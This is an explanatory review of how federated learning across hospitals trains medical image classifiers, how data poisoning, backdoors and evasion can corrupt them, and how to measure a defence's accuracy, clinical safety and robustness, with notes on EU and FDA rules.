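# Evaluating adversarial defences in federated learning for medical image classification

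## How hospitals train a shared image classifier and how it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from several holders without requiring them to share that data. Each holder trains the model on its own records and sends only the updated model to a central server, which merges the updated models into one. In medicine the holders are usually hospitals, and the model is often an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph of a skin lesion, a chest X-ray or a tissue slide and returns a diagnosis. Few hospitals have enough patients to train a good classifier alone, and data-protection law makes it hard to pool their images.

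In federated learning, every hospital has some influence over a model that all of them will use. A hospital that returns a corrupted model, on purpose or by mistake, can cause wrong diagnoses at the others. An adversarial defence is a change to the training procedure or the finished classifier that limits this damage. Some defences instead deal with images that someone alters during diagnosis.

### One round of training

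McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). They designed it for mobile phones, and hospitals have adopted it almost unchanged. Ciupek, Malawski and Pieciak (2025), in *Federated Learning*, reviewed 154 research papers on medical imaging and found that FedAvg and a variant with equal weights account for more than half of the applications.

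A round begins when the server sends the current model to every hospital. "Model" here means a long list of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the classifier outputs for a given image. Each hospital runs the model on a small batch of its own images, compares the outputs with the recorded diagnoses, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

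In this step $w$ stands for the parameters, $b$ for the batch and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows with the error. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The hospital works through all its images in this way, often several times over, and sends the result to the server, which averages:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

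There are $K$ hospitals, indexed by $k$, and $t$ is the round number. Hospital $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ training images, so its data share is $n_k/n$. It returns the parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. Every hospital then receives the new model $w_{t+1}$, and the next round starts.

Work on defences usually writes the same rule in terms of updates. The update of hospital $k$ is $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$, the change that its training made. Since the data shares add up to one, the formula becomes

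$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not generally produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. The average of a pair performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why all hospitals start each round from the same parameters.

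The average also puts no limit on how much one hospital's update can contribute, a weakness that most defences try to fix. Malkani (2026) points out in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that a single corrupted hospital can move the shared parameters arbitrarily far. A small data share offers little protection, because a hospital with a fiftieth of the images can cancel its low weight by sending an update fifty times as large.

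### How hospitals differ from phones

McMahan and colleagues expected the number of phones to be far larger than the average number of training examples per phone, with a random fraction of the phones taking part in each round. Medical federations are much smaller. *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022), a collection of seven healthcare datasets for testing federated methods, describes a setting with 2 to 50 reliable participants, or clients, that have large datasets, good computers and stable connections and all join every round. Its datasets have between two and six clients. Ciupek and colleagues describe two larger projects, one with 20 institutions and another with 71 sites.

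Fed-ISIC2019, the most important FLamby dataset for image classification, contains 23,247 close-up photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. The images come from four hospitals, but one hospital used three imaging systems over the years, and the benchmark treats each system as a separate client, making six clients in total. Malkani counts 9,930 training images (53.4% of the total) at the largest client and 351 (1.9%) at the smallest. The classes are also uneven. The most common class makes up 49% of the images and the rarest less than 1%, and several clients have no examples of some rare classes.

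A defence for thousands of phones can assume that one hostile participant is a negligible minority. That assumption fails with six skin clinics, where one hostile clinic is a sixth of the participants and, if it is the largest, supplies more than half of the data.

### Data heterogeneity, and the honest hospital that looks hostile

Data heterogeneity means the differences between clients in patients, diseases, equipment or labels. Tissue slides vary with the staining technique, storage and digital scanner, and magnetic resonance images vary with the protocol and vendor. One centre may see mostly healthy people while another receives referrals of advanced disease. These differences can worsen the shared model's performance. In a mammography project at three hospitals, summarised by Ciupek and colleagues, the model's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was nearly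 40% below that of ordinary deep learning at one site.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, express heterogeneity as a bound on how far the clients' gradients disagree:

$$\mathbb{E}_{j}\, \lVert \nabla f_j(w) - \nabla f(w) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2$$

Here $f_j$ is the loss on honest client $j$'s data, $f$ is the mean of these losses over all honest clients, and $\mathbb{E}_j$ is the average over honest clients. If $\zeta$ is zero, every honest hospital's data pull the model in the same direction. A larger $\zeta$ allows honest updates to differ more.

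The central difficulty for a defence is distinguishing a malicious hospital from an unusual one. The server cannot see the images, so it must judge a hospital by its update, and the simplest warning sign is an update far from the rest. But a hospital with unusual patients or an old scanner also sends such an update. In a minimal example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of clients each hold either $+1$ or $-1$, in almost equal numbers. The true mean is close to zero, but the median, a standard robust substitute for the mean, is either $+1$ or $-1$ and so represents only one group.

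They then made some digits much rarer than others and trained a digit classifier across 20 clients with no attacker present. When all clients had the same mix of digits, taking the median of each parameter gave 97.72% accuracy. When the mix differed between clients, the median gave 80.36%, while plain averaging still gave 98.75%. They attribute the loss to the model having learned only the most common classes. In a clinic, the classes that disappear would be the rare diseases, although this experiment used handwritten digits and a deliberately severe imbalance. Malkani found a related effect on real hospital data, where several robust rules gave less influence to whichever honest hospital sent the most distant updates. That was the smallest hospital in a heart-disease dataset and the largest centre in Fed-ISIC2019.

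Heterogeneity also helps real attackers hide. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an attack in which hostile clients copy one honest client's update every round, giving that client's data too much weight in the shared model. No filter can identify the copies as false, because the original update is honest.

### What an attacker can control

Attacks differ in when they act and in what the attacker has hold of.

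| Threat | When it acts | What the attacker controls | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during a hospital's local training | Labels or images at that hospital | The hospital trains correctly on false data |
| Model poisoning | When the hospital sends its update | The update itself | The average includes numbers that no honest training produced |
| Backdoor | Planted during training, active at diagnosis | Data or updates, and later a trigger in the image | The model errs only on images with the trigger |
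| Evasion | At diagnosis | The image that the finished model receives | The model, itself unchanged, misclassifies that image |

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* makes the same distinction between poisoned data and poisoned models. The distinction matters for testing because the two attackers can send different kinds of update. An attacker who can change only the labels is limited to updates that the hospital's normal training produces from the mislabelled data. In Malkani's experiments, this attacker reverses the numbering of the diagnoses, so that with eight classes the first becomes the eighth. An attacker who controls the update itself can send anything, such as the honest update with its sign reversed, random noise, or an update that deviates slightly but stays within the normal spread of honest updates. Researchers call a client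 that can send arbitrary updates Byzantine.

A backdoor can enter by either route. The attacker trains the model to give a chosen diagnosis when an image contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports that Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed a single client can plant a backdoor that survives averaging. Ordinary test images contain no trigger, so the model will pass a normal accuracy test.

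Evasion is possible without a corrupt hospital, but federation makes it easier because every participant receives a full copy of the model and could use it to work out which small changes to an image will make the model misclassify it. A defence that only screens updates has no effect on evasion, because there may be nothing wrong with the updates.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack makes the model worse across many images, and the hospitals will probably notice. A targeted attack, such as a backdoor, causes errors on inputs the attacker chose and leaves the remaining accuracy roughly unchanged. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, illustrate the danger with a hypothetical radiology system that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider added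 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. They argue that the absolute number of poisoned samples determines whether an attack works, so a larger dataset gives no protection. However, their survey lists the study they cite for this claim among work on large language models, and it is an open question whether the finding applies to image classifiers trained across hospitals.

### Malice and mistakes

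"Byzantine" behaviour can be accidental or deliberate. Karimireddy and colleagues use the word for system and network failures as well as for malicious participants, and Malkani lists hardware faults, badly calibrated imaging equipment and label-mapping errors among its causes.

An accidental labelling error can produce the same update as a deliberate attack. Suppose a consortium codes benign moles as 0 and melanomas as 1, but one hospital's export software reverses the codes. The hospital then unknowingly trains on reversed labels. Its update depends only on the starting model, the data and the training procedure, so it will match the update of an attacker who reversed the same labels on purpose. The server cannot distinguish the two updates, and they harm the shared model equally. A phone call to the hospital may be enough to get the export fixed, whereas an attacker can study the defence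 and adapt. Tests with randomly corrupted or reversed labels are therefore a fair check of a defence against accidents, but only a weak check against a determined attacker.

The term "malicious client" can mislead. In an experiment on brain scans, Ciupek and colleagues call the client with images of people with cognitive decline the supposed "malicious client" because its results deviated from those of the other clients. The passage is about data heterogeneity and describes no tampering.

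### Privacy is not integrity

Keeping images inside the hospital protects patients' privacy but does not ensure integrity, meaning that the data and updates behind the shared model are correct. McMahan and colleagues identified clients that send corrupted updates as a practical problem but left it outside the scope of their work.

The privacy protection is only partial, because someone who obtains a hospital's parameters can sometimes reconstruct information about its patients. Designers therefore add random noise to the training or the updates (differential privacy), or encrypt the updates so that the server can compute their average without reading them individually. These measures can interfere with defences against poisoning. For example, a server cannot inspect an update for signs of poisoning if it cannot read it. McMahan and colleagues also noted that the server does not need to know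 who sent each update, so clients could send them through an anonymous network. A defence could not then identify and exclude the client that sent a poisoned update. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws in the United States and the European Union may also restrict the comparisons across patients and institutions that would expose a poisoning campaign.

Ordinary network security doesn't fully prevent these attacks either. Ciupek and colleagues describe a German cardiac-imaging project that protected its connections with encryption, passwords and a list of permitted addresses. Those controls block outsiders, but a hospital with a valid password can still send a harmful update.

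### How far real attacks are on record

There is little evidence of attacks on working medical federations. Ciupek and colleagues observe that most medical federated learning takes place in simulation, with virtual clients on a single computing cluster. They also review five deployments at real hospitals. The difficulties they report there are mismatched data, sites that crashed or lost their connection, legal compliance and the risk that parameters leak patient information, but not poisoning attacks. The closest problem was unintentional irregularity in the mammography images, which contained breast implants, surgical clips and annotation labels.

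Abtahi and colleagues construct eight attack scenarios, including one in which a compromised institution causes a pathology classifier shared by several sites to misclassify rare cancers. They label all eight as projections, not documented incidents. They estimate that detecting the pathology attack would take more than a year, partly because distributed training obscures its source. If that is even roughly right, the absence of reported cases is weak evidence that no attack has happened. Simulations of what a hostile hospital could do to a model don't provide an estimate of how likely an attack is either.

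### Three things to ask of a defence

A defence has to meet three criteria at once. Accuracy is how well the model classifies unaltered images without an attack, which a defence can reduce every day even if no attack ever comes. Clinical safety concerns how the remaining errors affect patients, including which diseases the model misses and at which hospitals. Robustness is how much of the model's performance survives an attack. Meeting one criterion alone is easy. For example, a server that ignored every update would be immune to poisoning, but its model would never learn. The harder cases are defences that achieve good average accuracy and robustness by giving little weight to updates from the one hospital that sees most of the patients with a rare cancer.

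## Measuring accuracy and clinical safety

Most measures of accuracy and clinical safety start from four counts, which are set out in a table called the confusion matrix. For a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as either melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or harmless, a true positive (TP) is a melanoma labelled as melanoma, and a false negative (FN) is a melanoma labelled as harmless. A false positive (FP) is a harmless lesion labelled as melanoma, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless lesion labelled as harmless.

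### An attack that raises accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. The model correctly identifies 90 of the melanomas and 828 of the 900 harmless lesions. An attacker then poisons the training so that the model diagnoses melanoma less often. The poisoned model correctly identifies 60 melanomas and 864 harmless lesions.

| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
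| Missed melanomas | FN | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | FP | 72 | 36 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 92% | 96% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 91% | 78% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 98.8% | 95.6% |

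The attack quadruples the number of missed melanomas, and accuracy goes up. The reason is that accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity by how common the disease is. If $\pi$ is the share of melanomas in the test set,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{specificity}$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.1. The 30-point fall in sensitivity lowers accuracy by 3 points, and the 4-point rise in specificity raises it by 3.6. The same attack would have lowered accuracy if melanomas had made up more than about 12% of the test set, so whether the attack can be detected from accuracy depends on the mix of patients.

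A drop in sensitivity shows immediately that a model is missing more melanomas, but sensitivity does not account for false alarms. A model that labels every lesion as melanoma has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so neither figure means much without the other.

Balanced accuracy combines them and falls by 13 points in the example. With more than two diagnoses it is the mean of the sensitivities for all $C$ classes:

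$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\text{correctly classified images of class } c}{\text{all images of class } c}$$

Balanced accuracy, the mean of the sensitivities for each class, is a useful correction for uneven data. On Fed-ISIC2019, the skin-lesion benchmark with eight diagnoses, a model that always gave the most common diagnosis would score 49% on accuracy but only 12.5% on balanced accuracy. However, averaging can also hide an attack on a single disease. With eight classes, a 30-point fall in melanoma sensitivity lowers balanced accuracy by less than 4 points if the other classes stay the same, which a reader could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

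The predictive values are more useful to a doctor deciding how far to trust a given result. In the example, alarms become more reliable after the attack, but clearances become less reliable. One in 84 cleared lesions was a melanoma before the attack, compared with one in 23 afterwards. Two hospitals can report very different predictive values for the same model, because they depend on how common melanoma is among the lesions examined. With the original sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value is 56% where one in ten lesions is a melanoma, but about 10% where one in a hundred is.

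### The threshold behind every count

A classifier normally outputs a probability of melanoma, and the diagnosis comes from comparing that probability with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but also produces more false alarms. Every figure in the table therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) removes this dependence. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score $s^{+}$ than the score $s^{-}$ of a randomly chosen harmless lesion, with ties counting half:

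$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every melanoma ranks above every harmless lesion. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it may not reflect a complete clinical failure. Suppose a poisoned model halves every probability, and the clinic refers patients whose probability is above 0.5. The order and the AUROC do not change, but no probability can now exceed 0.5, so the clinic misses every melanoma.

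Sensitivity for a critical disease at a fixed operating threshold detects this failure, so it is a strong candidate for a safety measure. But a threshold of 0.5 may be stricter for a model trained with one defence than for a model trained with another. It is fairer to use the same rule to choose each model's threshold. For example, the evaluator could set each threshold to give 90% specificity on a validation set and then measure sensitivity on separate test images.

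Hospitals would notice the halved probabilities and correct for them if they chose a new threshold after each round of training, using images they trust, but not if they kept last year's threshold. An evaluation of poisoning should therefore set the threshold the way the hospitals do. In an evasion attack, the threshold is already set, so the evaluator has no reason to adjust it afterwards.

If researchers can choose any threshold, they can also report the same damage in two ways that both look honest. Suppose they lower the poisoned model's threshold until it again finds 90 melanomas, and false alarms rise to 200. A paper using the original threshold could report that the attack causes 30 additional missed cancers, while a paper using the lower one could report no additional missed cancers but 128 more false alarms. Readers need to know how each paper set its threshold to see that the two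 agree.

Classifiers that choose among many diagnoses often have no explicit threshold, because they return the class with the highest probability. An evaluator can still set one for melanoma by flagging every image whose melanoma probability exceeds a chosen value, even if another class is more probable.

### Weighting errors by harm

A missed melanoma is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The simplest way to include this in a measure is to choose a weight $w$, the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one missed melanoma, and add up the errors:

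$$\text{harm} = w \cdot \text{FN} + \text{FP}$$

In the example, the total is $10w + 72$ before the attack and $40w + 36$ after it. The two are equal at $w = 1.2$, so the attack did harm if a missed melanoma is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold is low enough that $w$ doesn't need to be estimated carefully.

Comparisons between defences are often less clear. Suppose one defence misses 12 melanomas and raises 90 false alarms on a set of 1,000 lesions, while another misses 8 and raises 180 on the same set. The second is better only if $w$ is above 22.5. A dermatologist, a patient with a family history of melanoma and a manager with a six-month waiting list for biopsies could reasonably disagree about whether it is, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority to decide. Publishing the break-even weight lets each of them apply their own judgement. If a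 study must use one weight, clinicians and patients should set it before anyone sees the results, because otherwise researchers could easily choose one that favours their preferred defence.

The standard measures already contain a harm weight $w$, even when a study does not specify one, and its value is not chosen on clinical grounds. In accuracy, $w$ is 1. In balanced accuracy, it is the ratio of harmless lesions to melanomas in the test set, which is 9 in the example and would be 19 if melanomas made up 5% of the images.

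With eight diagnoses there are 56 possible kinds of error, and some have much worse clinical consequences than others. A doctor will probably still remove a melanoma that the classifier mistakes for another skin cancer, but may send the patient home if the classifier mistakes it for a mole. Agreeing on a weight for every kind of error would be hard. A workable compromise is to group the diagnoses by what the doctor would do next and count only the errors that change that decision.

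### Calibration

The harm weight also determines the best threshold. If a patient has probability $p$ of melanoma, sending the patient home has an expected harm of $wp$, and a referral has an expected harm of $1-p$. Referral is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+w}$$

With $w = 9$, the clinic should refer anyone whose risk is above 10%. This works only if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the disease. If an attack halves the probabilities, a patient with a true risk of 16% appears to have a risk of 8%, and the clinic does not refer them.

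A common summary is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the $n$ test images into bins by predicted probability, so that bin $m$ has $n_m$ images, a mean prediction $\bar{p}_m$ and an observed share of melanomas $o_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert o_m - \bar{p}_m \rvert$$

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that assigned a 10% risk to every lesion in the example would have a calibration error of zero but could not distinguish one patient from another. The average can also hide errors near the clinic's 10% threshold, where they matter most. When most images are harmless lesions with predictions near zero, those bins dominate the sum. A plot of observed against predicted risk near the threshold is more informative.

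A federated model can be well calibrated on the combined data of all hospitals but miscalibrated at each one, predicting risks that are too low where the disease is common and too high where it is rare. This can happen without an attack. A defence that changes how much each hospital contributes to training may reduce or worsen the problem, and only a calibration check at each hospital will show which.

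### The worst-served hospital

Large hospitals' results can mask a drop in sensitivity at a small one. For example, a consortium's test set might contain 400 melanomas, 20 of them at its smallest hospital. If a defence gives that hospital's updates little weight and sensitivity there drops from 90% to 50%, eight more of its melanomas go undetected, but sensitivity across the consortium falls by only two percentage points. The lowest sensitivity at any single hospital reveals the problem, so it is a natural safety measure for federated learning.

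Its weakness is the small number of cases. Suppose the model finds 18 of 20 melanomas, an observed sensitivity $\hat{p}$ of 90%. The Wilson formula, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = 69.9\% \text{ to } 97.2\%$$

with $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$. The data are thus compatible with a model that misses 3% of melanomas and with one that misses 30%. (The simpler textbook formula gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end.) With 90 of 100 melanomas found, the interval narrows to 82.6% to 94.5%.

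Taking the minimum over several hospitals makes matters worse, because the lowest estimate tends to be low partly by chance. If six hospitals have 20 melanomas each and the true sensitivity is 90% at all of them, there is a 58% chance that at least one will have a measured sensitivity of 80% or less. If a study reports only the worst hospital, readers could mistake random variation for a failure of the defence.

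This limit affects real benchmarks. Fed-ISIC2019 uses about 80% of its images for training. If its smallest client, with 351 training images, follows the same split, it has roughly 88 test images. A disease that makes up a tenth of them would have about nine cases.

Comparing models on the same images can reveal a difference that their separate confidence intervals leave uncertain. Suppose the attack reduces the number of detected melanomas from 18 to 12 out of 20. The interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 38.7% to 78.1% and overlaps the interval for 18 out of 20. But if six melanomas changed from found to missed and none changed the other way, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. Authors should therefore publish how many cases changed in each direction, along with the two percentages.

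Accuracy also needs to be measured separately for each patient group. An attacker may target one demographic group across all hospitals, as in the hypothetical lung-cancer attack that Abtahi and colleagues describe, and a breakdown by hospital could then look normal. Breaking the results down by both hospital and group would locate the harm more precisely, but most of the resulting subgroups would have too few cases to measure accuracy reliably.

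### A missed patient and a missed attacker

Papers on federated defences use "false negative" for two different errors.

| | Error about a patient | Error about a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | The model clears someone who is ill | The server accepts a hostile hospital's update |
| False positive | The model flags someone who is healthy | The server excludes an honest hospital |

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) avoids the ambiguity by using different terms for errors about hospitals. Its method looks for malicious clients when encryption prevents the server from reading individual updates. A "misdetection" is a malicious client that the method labels harmless, and a "false alarm" is a harmless client that it labels malicious.

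They divide both error totals by the number of all clients, and note that the results are therefore not strictly probabilities. If three of 15 clients were hostile and a filter missed all three, its misdetection score would be 3/15, or 0.2. A reader who took this for an ordinary false-negative rate would think the filter had caught most of the attackers. The ordinary rate would be 100%, because it divides by the number of hostile clients.

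Errors in detecting hostile clients don't always lead to errors in diagnosis, and diagnostic errors can occur even when detection is perfect. A server can miss an attacker without harming patients if the attacker's update is too weak to change any diagnosis. It can also detect every attacker but wrongly exclude an honest hospital with unusual cases, which causes the model to miss disease in some patients. An evaluation therefore needs to measure diagnostic sensitivity even when the defence detects hostile clients well.

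### What federated studies report

Few evaluations seem to combine accuracy, robustness to attack and sensitivity for a critical disease, although there does not appear to be a published count. The best available indication comes from benchmarks. In *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images*, Mao, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare 20 federated algorithms on 22 medical image datasets. They criticise earlier benchmarks for concentrating on accuracy, and add privacy and efficiency to their own. Their overview of three medical benchmarks lists "performance" as the only evaluation for two of them, including FLamby, and lists neither resistance to attack nor clinical safety for any of the three. Three benchmarks are a small sample, and individual papers on attacks may well report more, but a researcher who adopts one of these benchmarks will have to add both criteria.

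Readers can sometimes calculate a missing sensitivity from the other results. With two diagnoses and a known share of melanomas, accuracy and balanced accuracy give two equations for the two unknowns, sensitivity and specificity. An accuracy of 92.4%, a balanced accuracy of 78% and a melanoma share of 10% imply that sensitivity was 60%. With eight diagnoses there are eight unknown sensitivities, so two equations are not enough. Publishing the full confusion matrix for each hospital, with and without the attack, would provide these figures with very little extra work, although hospitals may object that very small counts could identify patients.

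Papers on targeted attacks come closest to measuring clinical safety, because they usually report how often the attack produces the intended misdiagnosis. However, this is only part of the false-negative rate. If the attacker wants melanomas to be classified as moles, a melanoma classified as a harmless blood-vessel lesion doesn't count as a successful attack, even though the cancer has still been missed.

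### From test images to patients

Even flawless testing would measure only errors on images, while harm to patients depends on how clinicians respond to the model's results. A dermatologist may order a biopsy despite a benign result, or may trust the model and overlook a lesion that would otherwise have looked suspicious. The same 40 missed melanomas could therefore lead to many untreated cancers or very few.

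A test set also doesn't measure the effects of delay. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) describes delays in diagnosis or treatment as a way cyber incidents can harm patients. A missed melanoma that a doctor finds at a check-up three months later may have done little damage or may have spread, but the confusion matrix counts one false negative in either case. False alarms also have delayed effects, because they fill the biopsy list and can lead doctors to ignore the model.

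The test images may be unrepresentative. Research collections often contain more clear-cut cases and more rare diseases than an ordinary clinic sees, and some of their recorded diagnoses are wrong. In a federation, the test images usually stay at the hospitals and each hospital reports its own results, so a hostile hospital could falsify its results as well as its updates. Test data that no participant controls would prevent this, but somebody would have to obtain the images and the legal permission to use them.

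These measures are still useful for comparing defences. If a model misses 10 melanomas with one defence and 40 with another on the same representative images, the second defence would be safer only in an unusual clinic. But a figure such as "30 more missed cancers per 1,000 lesions" describes results on a test set, and predicting harm to patients also requires evidence about how doctors use the model.

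### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets separate requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this category covers most medical AI, including diagnostic imaging software. A device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the category.

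The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle, but sets no minimum figure and names no measure. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the "relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In the melanoma example, a provider that declared only an accuracy of 92.4% would be publishing a true figure, but it would be open to dispute whether accuracy was the relevant metric.

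The Act also divides the subject differently from the research literature. It uses "robustness" for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A hospital that reverses its labels by mistake would therefore fall under a different paragraph of Article 15 from one that does so on purpose. The cybersecurity paragraph calls for measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples (the altered images used in evasion attacks). It describes model poisoning as the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, whereas in federated learning research the term means a client's manipulation of its own update.

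It is also unclear who counts as an attacker. The same paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a hospital in the consortium is an authorised participant. A court might decide that the explicit reference to data poisoning covers attacks by such a hospital anyway. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions more generally.

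None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the high-risk requirements will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists no change to Article 15 among the main amendments. It also explains that a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Whether another round of federated training counts as a significant change could matter a great deal to a consortium that updates its model every few months.

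The amendment may also make it easier to check results for particular patient groups. Cuatrecasas describe it as allowing providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards.

The rules could change again before 2028. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI and to apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

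### What the FDA recommends

The most specific US document, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". According to Faegre Drinker's summary, *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, the validation section covers how to describe a study and assess its results, and when the study design should account for how the doctor and device perform together. Testing them together comes closer to measuring patient harm than testing the model alone.

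The cybersecurity section of the FDA's draft guidance lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should address. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency describes poisoning as the deliberate injection of inauthentic or maliciously modified data, and says evasion includes crafting inputs to deceive a model. The list also includes performance drift, where manipulation makes the model worse by changing the underlying data distribution.

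Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. The cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 is already final and covers medical devices with software in general. The FDA explains in its introduction that manufacturers need not follow the recommendations if another approach satisfies the law. The legislation behind the guidance is binding, and includes a section on "cyber devices" that requires manufacturers to maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

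The draft may already be influencing FDA reviews. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in cybersecurity questions about AI devices since the draft and a related industry report appeared, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products that do not connect to the internet. This is one law firm's impression of its own clients' cases, but it suggests that manufacturers would be unwise to wait for the final text before testing their defences.

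## Measuring robustness and designing the benchmark

A robustness result describes one combination of defence, attack, dataset and clients, and changing any of the four can reverse it. FLAME, a defence that filters the clients' updates, limits their size and adds noise, did well in one large benchmark and badly in another. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found it the most effective defence against targeted attacks. In *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a simple backdoor worked on 84% of triggered images with FLAME and on 58% with no defence.

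Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). With two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the images among clients, this made 2,040 combinations. Dao and colleagues implemented 14 backdoor attacks and 17 backdoor defences for photographs, handwriting and text. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in the tests of 50 published defences and then retested three defences. None of these experiments used medical images, but they provide much of the evidence on how the design of a test affects its result.

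### The cost of a defence and the damage of an attack

An evaluator needs the accuracy of the defended model with and without an attack, and the same two figures for plain averaging. Suppose tests of plain averaging and two defences gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82% | 40% | 42 points |
| Defence A | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
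| Defence B | 55% | 53% | 2 points |

Defence B has the smallest drop because it had already ruined the model and the attack had little left to damage. It helps to split the total loss into two parts. If $A_0$ is the clean accuracy of plain averaging, $A_D$ the clean accuracy with the defence and $A_D^{\text{att}}$ the accuracy with the defence under attack, then

$$A_0 - A_D^{\text{att}} = (A_0 - A_D) + (A_D - A_D^{\text{att}})$$

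The first bracket is the performance that the hospitals lose by using the defence, even if nobody attacks. The second is the further loss that an attack causes despite the defence. Defence A loses 2 points in the first bracket and 10 in the second, while Defence B loses 27 and 2.

The same calculation works with balanced accuracy or with sensitivity for a critical disease, and the choice can change the conclusion. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images in nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and attacked a model that used the trimmed mean, a rule that discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. The imbalance lowered the mean accuracy per class under attack to 27%, but raised overall accuracy under attack from 43% on the original, balanced data to 48%. The model still classified the common class fairly well, and that class dominated the overall figure, as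 the most common diagnosis could in Fed-ISIC2019.

Averages over clients can also hide how badly an attack affects individual clients. In a handwriting test by Khan and colleagues, an attack reduced the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, but accuracy was below 66% for most clients. Only two of the 50 papers they reviewed reported results for individual clients.

### Attack success rate

For a backdoor or another targeted attack, the usual measure is the attack success rate:

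$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class}}{\text{triggered images that truly belong to other classes}}$$
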